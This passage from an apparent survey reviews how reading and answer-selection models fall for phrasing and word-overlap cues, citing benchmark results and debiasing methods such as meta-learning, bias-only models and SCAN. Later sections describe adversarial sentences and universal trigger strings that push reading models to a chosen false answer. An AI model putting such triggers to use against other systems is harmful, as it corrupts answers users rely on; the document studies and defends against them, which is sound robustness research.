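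In a pilot study with 200 questions, GPT-4 scored 68.7% with the full documents and 70.4% with summaries. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored 53.7% and 60.7%. Cao and colleagues suggest that related but non-causal events in the full documents misled the models. But the documents are also much longer than the summaries, so the models may instead have missed the relevant facts.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, report errors by type of distractor. Their benchmark has 4,145 passages, each with three questions. One asks about a cause or effect described in the passage, one about the result of a new action, and one about what would have happened if the past had been different. Every question has one right option and four wrong ones:

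- A causal reversal swaps the cause and the effect.
- An irrelevant fact is true according to the passage but has no causal link to the question.
- An unfounded statement has no support in the passage.
- A contradictory statement conflicts with the passage or the question.

Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the wrong options, with an explanation of why each was wrong. Annotators then edited and filtered the options. On the questions about causes and effects in the passage, Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.5% and GPT-5 93.0% without worked examples. People scored 95.8% on a sample of 100.

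Li and colleagues analysed the errors of two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Irrelevant facts accounted for 45.6% of Gemini's errors and 55.4% of Qwen's. If all four kinds of distractor were equally likely to mislead the models, each would account for 25%. Causal reversals accounted for only 13.6% of Gemini's errors and 16.7% of Qwen's. Gemini chose an irrelevant fact on about 190 of the 4,145 questions and a reversal on fewer than 60, so it usually got the direction of cause and effect right.

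The errors changed with the type of question. On questions about a different past, Gemini chose unfounded statements in half of its errors and irrelevant facts in only 16.5%. A model may therefore rarely choose a kind of distractor on one type of question but choose it more often on another.

A smaller experiment suggests that word overlap can lead models to choose reversals more often. Li and colleagues repeated the passage's relevant sentences in the prompt and tested three small models on 500 questions about causes and effects. Llama 3.2 chose fewer irrelevant facts (36 instead of 46) but more reversals (46 instead of 37), and the two Qwen models changed in the same direction. Li and colleagues suggest that models chose more reversals because these name the same events as the repeated sentences. The changes are small, but the repetition should not have led a model to choose more reversals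 if it had worked out the direction of cause and effect.

Neither benchmark controls for connectives. The SemEval options are short descriptions of events, which leaves little room for a phrase such as "due to", but the organisers do not report checking for such phrases. The instructions for *METER* required wrong options to match the right one in style and length. This may balance connectives in some questions, but not necessarily in all.

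One *METER* question is about why a referee stopped a boxing match. The right option uses "due to" and gives the challenger's failure to recover from knockdowns as the reason. Gemini 3 Flash chose an option that uses "because" and gives the referee's standing count as the reason. Both options contain a connective, so the presence of one can't explain the error. To test whether connectives matter across the benchmark, someone could count how often they occur in right and wrong options, and compare accuracy on questions where only a wrong option has one with accuracy on the other questions.

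### When the distractor is at fault

A distractor may itself be a defensible answer, or it may make the original answer doubtful. Jia and Liang checked 100 added sentences that had fooled a model and found only one that could count as contradicting the right answer, because "Islamic" had replaced "Muslim". No one corrected the output of the program in *TASA*, and annotators judged that the original answer was still correct in only 79.1% of a sample of its altered paragraphs. Some of BERT's apparent errors on those paragraphs may therefore be reasonable answers.

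Causal questions are especially open to dispute. Three annotators for the SemEval task judged whether one event directly caused another, and their agreement was 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The organisers used majority votes and dropped cases where all three disagreed, but people could still dispute some of the remaining labels.

A more serious problem is that one sample question in *METER* has no correct option. The question is why Aimery of Cyprus adopted the title of king around April or May 1196. According to the passage, he may have done so then "because" the Pope called him king in a letter that December. The official answer is that the Pope called him king in the letter, but a letter from December can't have caused something in the spring. Here "because" introduces evidence for the date, not the cause of the event. A model that treats every "because" as introducing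 a cause would still be marked correct.

Distractors may also be unlike real text. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", Jia and Liang added the sentence "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption". Writers rarely end a paragraph about Kenya with such a sentence. The error reveals a weakness in the model, but the score on these paragraphs doesn't predict how often the model will fail in ordinary use.

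An artificial pattern in a test can also make a model look better than it is. After Jia and Liang trained a model on paragraphs with added sentences, its score on their test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, it scored 39.2. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual false answers, so the higher score on the original test did not mean that it had stopped relying on word overlap.

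A distractor can also cause errors for reasons unrelated to the suspected cue. In another experiment, Jia and Liang added ten common English words to each paragraph, without deliberately including any from the question, and the average score of four models fell from 75.7 to 46.1. Because Jia and Liang searched for the most harmful words, random ones would probably lower scores less. Still, the result shows that extra text can disrupt a model even when it isn't designed to resemble the question. A tester can measure this disruption separately by using a control of the same length in the same position, like the sentence about the festival with "after".

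## What reduces reliance on phrasing cues, and how well does it work?

Researchers have tried to reduce reliance on cues by changing the training data, the training procedure or the way a trained model chooses an answer. No published study appears to have tested a remedy for reliance on "due to" in a sentence selector, and many experiments concern word overlap instead. The remedies differ in whether developers must know the cue beforehand, how much they lower accuracy on ordinary data, and whether the model still favors reasons as answers to why-questions.

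### Changing the training data

The most direct remedy is to make the cue useless in the training data by making it equally common in right and wrong candidates. In the invented collection of 1,000 candidates for why-questions, "due to" occurs in 40% of the 100 right candidates and 5% of the 900 wrong ones. If a developer adds 525 wrong candidates that contain the phrase, it occurs in 570 of 1,425 wrong candidates, also 40%. But this takes more than five new candidates for every right answer, and it doesn't balance other cues such as "because" or "as a result of".

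Developers can balance many cues at once by using correct answers to other why-questions as wrong candidates. If each answer serves as a wrong candidate equally often, its wording alone can't predict the label, and developers don't have to list the cues. Balanced COPA applies the same principle.

Borrowed answers are usually about something else, so the right candidate stands out by its word overlap with the question, which gives the model a new shortcut in place of the old one. Borrowing from questions about the same text reduces this problem, but some of the borrowed sentences may then be right answers too. If every candidate gives a reason, training can't teach a model that a why-question calls for one. Including some wrong candidates that give reasons and some that don't should let the model learn this.

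Variety also matters in training with added distractor sentences, because a model can learn to ignore a distractor that always appears in the same place. Ho and colleagues report that later training data with distractors in varying positions significantly improved robustness. Examples that a model can answer from a cue alone can also be deleted, but Kavumba and colleagues note that this can leave a smaller and less varied training set.

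### Learning from a small balanced set

In their 2021 study, Kavumba and colleagues used a small balanced set to guide training on ordinary data. Their method is a form of meta-learning, which adjusts how a model learns as well as what it learns. It repeats three steps:

1. Starting from the current weights θ, train for k steps on ordinary examples, which gives temporary weights θₖ.
2. Measure the loss of θₖ on a batch from the balanced set.
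3. Go back to θ and change it in the direction that would reduce this loss: θ ← θ − β∇L(θₖ), where β is the step size.

If the model learns from the ordinary examples to rely on "due to", it does badly on the balanced batch with its temporary weights, and the third step counteracts that reliance.

For COPA, the researchers used 450 original items for the first step and 100 balanced ones for the second. They compared this method with ordinary training, with training on all 1,000 balanced items, and with adversarial training, which penalises a model for relying on cues in the answers alone. They also tested the method on Cs-Ex. As before, easy items are those that a model had solved from the answers alone.

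| Model and training | COPA, easy | COPA, hard | Cs-Ex, easy | Cs-Ex, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.0% | 71.3% | 95.0% | 62.1% |
| Smaller RoBERTa, balanced items | 78.4% | 78.1% | – | – |
| Smaller RoBERTa, adversarial | 76.3% | 57.0% | 93.8% | 54.8% |
| Smaller RoBERTa, meta-learning | 87.9% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 78.6% |
| Larger RoBERTa, ordinary | 90.5% | 83.9% | 98.0% | 79.1% |
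| Larger RoBERTa, balanced items | 90.0% | 88.1% | – | – |
| Larger RoBERTa, adversarial | 70.0% | 56.5% | 94.0% | 59.0% |
| Larger RoBERTa, meta-learning | 92.6% | 89.7% | 98.9% | 87.1% |

Meta-learning gave the best score in every column and did not lower scores on the easy items. For the smaller model on COPA, however, the gap between easy and hard items was 8.7 points after ordinary training and 9.5 after meta-learning. Meta-learning may therefore have made the smaller model better at COPA in general while the model still benefited from the cues. Training on balanced items nearly closed the gap.

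The evidence from Cs-Ex is stronger, because the smaller model's gap fell from 33 points to 19. Its guiding set contained 288 easy and 288 hard items, so nobody had to name a cue or write new questions. However, no comparison model was trained in the ordinary way with extra weight on such hard items, so some of the gain could come from emphasising them rather than from the three-step procedure.

### Letting a second model account for the cue

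Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, took a different approach. They first trained a crude model that could use only the cue, known as a bias-only model. They then trained the main model together with it, and used the main model alone at test time. In the simplest version, the combined probability of candidate i is

p̂ᵢ = pᵢbᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼbⱼ

where pᵢ comes from the main model and bᵢ from the bias-only model. Training computes the loss from p̂ but changes only the main model.

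The 100 invented why-questions from the first section have three candidates each. In 90, only the right candidate has a connective, and in the other ten, as in the bridge question, only a wrong candidate has one. A bias-only model whose only input is which candidates have connectives should learn to give a probability of 0.90 to the candidate with a connective and 0.05 to each of the others. In this example, the main model starts by giving each candidate a probability of 1/3. The table shows how strongly each question pushes up the score of its right candidate, and the net push on the main model's weight for connectives across all 100 questions.

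| Training | Right candidate, cue works | Right candidate, cue misleads | Net push towards connectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.67 | 56.7 |
| Reweighted | 0.07 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| Combined with the bias-only model | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0 |

In the last row, the 90 questions where the cue works each push the weight up by 0.10, and the other 10 each push it down by 0.90, so the effects cancel. Because the bias-only model already accounts for the cue, learning it would not reduce the main model's training loss. Reweighting, a simpler method that Clark and colleagues used for comparison, multiplies each example's loss by 1 − b, where b is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the right answer.

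Of their experiments, the one with artificial cues comes closest to testing a phrasing cue. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They put a "0", "1" or "2" in front of the second sentence, and in training this token matched the label 80% of the time. When the tokens were random at test time, an older type of neural network scored 69.4% after ordinary training and 76.3% after combined training. A network trained with random tokens scored 78.9%, so combined training recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy. But when the token still predicted the label at test time, combined training lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 81.3%, because the model relied less on a useful cue.

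A connective has a more complicated effect, because it is evidence for an answer to a why-question but not to a who-question. In the invented collection with equal numbers of candidates for why-questions and for others, "due to" multiplies a candidate's odds of being right by 12.7 for why-questions. For the other questions, it leaves the odds unchanged. A bias-only model that can't see the question has to use the average over the whole collection, a factor of 5.5. If the combined model fits the data perfectly, the main model must supply the remaining factor:

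- For why-questions, it is 12.7 / 5.5 = 2.3, so a weaker preference for the phrase survives.
- For other questions, it is 1 / 5.5 = 0.18, so the main model alone penalises a candidate for containing "due to".

Clark and colleagues observed this kind of overcorrection. In another artificial dataset, a second token indicated whether the first was reliable. When it was unreliable, the main model gave the label associated with the first token an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

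They replaced log b in the combination with g(x) · log b, where g(x) is a learned, non-negative number that sets how much weight the bias-only model gets for each example. g(x) went to about 0 or 1.9 depending on whether the second token was present, and the average probability rose to 34.5%. In answer selection, g(x) could go to 0 for who-questions.

The model can also set g(x) near 0 everywhere and learn the cue as usual. This happened on Jia and Liang's paragraphs with added sentences, where the bias-only model looked for sentences that shared many words with the question. BiDAF, a reading model from before BERT, scored 42.5 F1 after ordinary training and 42.3 with the learned g(x). A penalty that kept the bias-only model in use raised the score to 51.8, but the score on ordinary paragraphs fell from 80.6 to 75.9.

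That gain of nine points probably overstates what a developer could expect. Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using results on the test set, as they acknowledge. They also designed the bias-only model to ignore numbers and pronouns, because the added sentences never shared these with the question. Without this adjustment, the score was 48.3.

Building a bias-only model normally requires knowing the cue. One way to avoid this is to give the model all of the candidates' text but not the question, so that it can learn any phrasing cue. Another, described by Ho and colleagues, is to use a model that is very small or has had little training, on the assumption that it will mostly learn shortcuts. The earlier evidence that models tend to learn shortcuts first supports this assumption, but such a model will also learn to answer questions that are easy for legitimate reasons, so the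 main model gets less practice on those too.

### SCAN

Most remedies were developed for other tasks, but SCAN was designed for answer selection. Zhong and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, it is the first method to reduce spurious correlations in that task. It starts from the same RoBERTa model as TANDA and adds two components during training, and it doesn't require a list of cues.

The first component weights each training example to make the model's features less correlated. Suppose 40 of 100 candidates have both a connective and the right reason, 40 have neither, 10 have only the connective and 10 have only the right reason. If the last 20 count four times as much as the others, all four groups have a total weight of 40. A connective is then equally common with and without the right reason, so it no longer helps to predict the label.

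SCAN does this for the 768 numbers in the summary vector of each question-candidate pair. An ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relationships, so the program first passes each number x through several random functions of the form √2 cos(ωx + φ). It then chooses weights that minimise

Σⱼ<ₖ ‖Ĉⱼₖ‖²

where Ĉⱼₖ contains the weighted covariances between the transformed versions of features j and k. Training alternates between adjusting the example weights and adjusting the model. Unlike in the example with connectives, nobody knows what the 768 features represent. If none of them represents the right reason, reweighting the examples can't separate it from the connective.

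The second component tries to remove bias from the summary vector h. One small network computes a bias vector b from h, and another turns h − b into a debiased vector d, from which the program predicts the label. A contrastive loss then moves h towards d and away from b:

loss = −log( exp(sim(h, d)/τ) / [exp(sim(h, d)/τ) + exp(sim(h, b)/τ)] )

Here sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ is a constant. After training, SCAN discards both components and scores candidates with RoBERTa alone, so it needs no extra computation when choosing answers.

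These formulas don't separate harmful biases from the useful expectations that Zhong and colleagues want to keep. The program can use only the labels to distinguish them, and both predict the labels.

The table gives precision at 1. Removing both components from SCAN leaves TANDA.

| Method | WikiQA | ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|
| TANDA | 83.54% | 72.50% |
| SCAN without example weights | 85.23% | 74.00% |
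| SCAN without the bias vector | 85.23% | 75.00% |
| SCAN | 87.76% | 78.50% |

Both components helped, and SCAN improved accuracy on ordinary data. The test sets are small, so the total gains are ten of 237 questions on WikiQA and twelve of 200 on ANTIQUE. More importantly, the test questions contain the same regularities as the training questions, so the results show that SCAN selects answers better, but not that it relies less on cues.

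The robustness tests don't settle this either, because neither changes the relationship between phrasing and right answers in the way a test of phrasing cues would need to. In one, the researchers swapped, inserted or deleted characters in 30% of the samples. In the other, they reversed the labels of 20% of the training pairs. SCAN scored higher than TANDA in both, but it also scored higher without these changes. On WikiQA, each method answered two fewer questions correctly with the altered characters. With the reversed labels, SCAN answered eight fewer correctly and TANDA seven fewer.

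SCAN chose the sentence labelled correct on the Cricket Wireless question, but that example is about word overlap. Another example may involve phrasing. When asked for easy ways to get a toddler to sleep, TANDA chose a reply that begins "There are plenty of ways" and then recommends Pepto-Bismol and peppermint. SCAN chose one that suggests playing with the child and lying down beside them. The opening of TANDA's reply fits the form of the question, but the reply also repeats "ways" and "sleep", so either phrasing or word overlap could explain the choice.

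### Subtracting the shortcut when the model answers

The counterfactual variable control of Yu and colleagues also trains two predictors together, but it can keep both when it answers. The main branch of the network reads the passage, question and options, while the shortcut branch reads the same input without the question. The score of option i is

rᵢsᵢ − c · sᵢ

where rᵢ is the main branch's probability, sᵢ is the shortcut branch's, and c is a number between 0 and 1.

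For the bridge question, suppose the main branch gives candidates A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the shortcut branch gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying the two gives 0.28, 0.10 and 0.01, so A, the ferry sentence, would win. The program then subtracts c times the shortcut probabilities. With c = 0.4, this leaves 0, 0.02 and −0.03, so B wins. With c = 0.3, A would still win, so a small extra network sets c for each item. A simpler variant drops the shortcut branch after training, as Clark and colleagues do.

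The table shows BERT's accuracy with and without the subtraction. The altered tests replace one wrong option with either the right answer to another question about the same passage or a random sentence from the passage.

| Dataset | Guessing | Ordinary options | Answer to another question | Sentence from the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest | 25% | 68.9 → 68.1 | 63.9 → 69.1 | 20.2 → 26.8 |
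| DREAM | 33% | 61.5 → 60.1 | 47.5 → 49.6 | 20.9 → 23.7 |
| RACE | 25% | 64.7 → 64.4 | 56.0 → 56.7 | 36.6 → 39.1 |

Accuracy on ordinary items falls only slightly, but most of the gains are small too. On DREAM, when an option is an answer to another question, accuracy is still below the 50% that a model could reach without using the question. When an option is a sentence from the passage, BERT remains below chance on DREAM and only just above it on MCTest. On average over four altered tests, the subtraction gained 6.1 points on MCTest, 2.3 on DREAM and 1.4 on RACE. The simple combination of Clark and colleagues gained 5.1 points on MCTest and 1.0 on RACE, and lost 0.1 on DREAM.

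To use this method, developers need to know which part of the input a shortcut ignores, but not which words it relies on. In answer selection, the shortcut branch would read only the candidates. A capable language model can sometimes infer the question from the candidates, as the partial-input tests suggested, so the subtraction might then remove sound reasoning along with the phrasing cues.

### Screening out added sentences

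Answer selection can protect a reading system from misleading text added to a paragraph. In *Tackling Adversarial Examples in QA via Answer Sentence Selection*, Ren, Du and Wang (2018) trained a network to pick the sentence most likely to contain the answer, and gave only that sentence to the reading system BiDAF. On 1,000 paragraphs to which Jia and Liang had added strings of words that were especially harmful to BiDAF, its F1 score was 4.8 when it read the whole paragraph and 52.3 when it read only the selected sentence.

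The selector picked a sentence with the answer in 657 paragraphs and the added words in 141. Jia and Liang had searched for words that mislead BiDAF, so many of those words would probably not have misled a different network anyway. Words chosen to mislead the selector might do so much more often. Added sentences that imitate the question are more like ordinary wrong candidates, but Ren and colleagues left them for future work.

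Majumder, Samant and Durrett (2021), in *Model Agnostic Answer Reranking System for Adversarial Question Answering*, tested a defence against misleading sentences added to a paragraph. Their program reranks a reading model's ten best answers by how many words from names each answer's sentence shares with the question. It needs no retraining. BERT's F1 score rose from 40.9 to 61.2 on paragraphs with the most harmful added sentence, but fell from 89.4 to 80.2 on ordinary paragraphs.

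This defence is itself a word-overlap shortcut. It works because the added sentences often use different names from those in the question. Majumder and colleagues argue that so large a gain from a simple rule casts doubt on the test as a measure of robustness. Their program also does not account for the type of question, so it can select a sentence with the right names even if the answer has the wrong form.

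Another of their experiments used strings of words that earlier researchers had found to make reading models give a chosen answer. According to Ho and colleagues, these strings worked on 72% of the why-questions in SQuAD. The string for why-questions contains the connective "because" and ends with the false answer "to kill american people". Re-ranking by names didn't help BiDAF on why-questions, where its F1 score was 51.9 before and 51.6 after, although it raised the scores for who-, when- and where-questions by two to five points. The why-question string contains several other words, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of "because". BERT was not vulnerable to these strings, probably because the earlier researchers had used BiDAF to find them.

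In the bridge example, none of the candidates contains a name, so the program would leave their order unchanged.

### Recent work

Some recent remedies target single words. During training, *DBR* (2025), a method for text classifiers, hides words that act as shortcuts and aligns the model's outputs so that these words have less influence. Applying this to "due to" could weaken the shortcut, but it could also weaken the legitimate expectation that a why-question calls for a reason.

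*LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) studies language models whose rankings depend on the order of the input passages. Correcting this during training worked better than combining the rankings of several shuffled lists afterwards. Shuffling would not remove a phrasing cue such as "due to", because the phrase stays in the candidate answer wherever that answer appears in the list.

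*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, such as "contains the word *never*", as short pieces of code. UNMASK keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. To test whether the trained classifier uses a pattern, another language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and UNMASK measures whether the probability of the associated label falls. Finally, it retrains the classifier's last layer on data in which each pattern occurs equally often with every label.

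For natural language inference, the program confirmed that BERT used nine of ten candidate patterns and RoBERTa six. Retraining raised accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points on HANS, a test where word overlap often suggests the wrong label. For sentiment classification, the program found no pattern that the model used, and rebalancing the data for the unused patterns didn't help. These results support checking that a model relies on a cue before trying to remove it.

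Ravuru and Srivastava also found suspicious patterns in RewardBench2, a collection of better and worse responses for testing reward models, but they did not try to remove them from a reward model. Their program could reword candidate answers to measure how much an answer selector's scores depend on "due to", but a developer would still have to compare questions for which the phrase is evidence with questions for which it is not.
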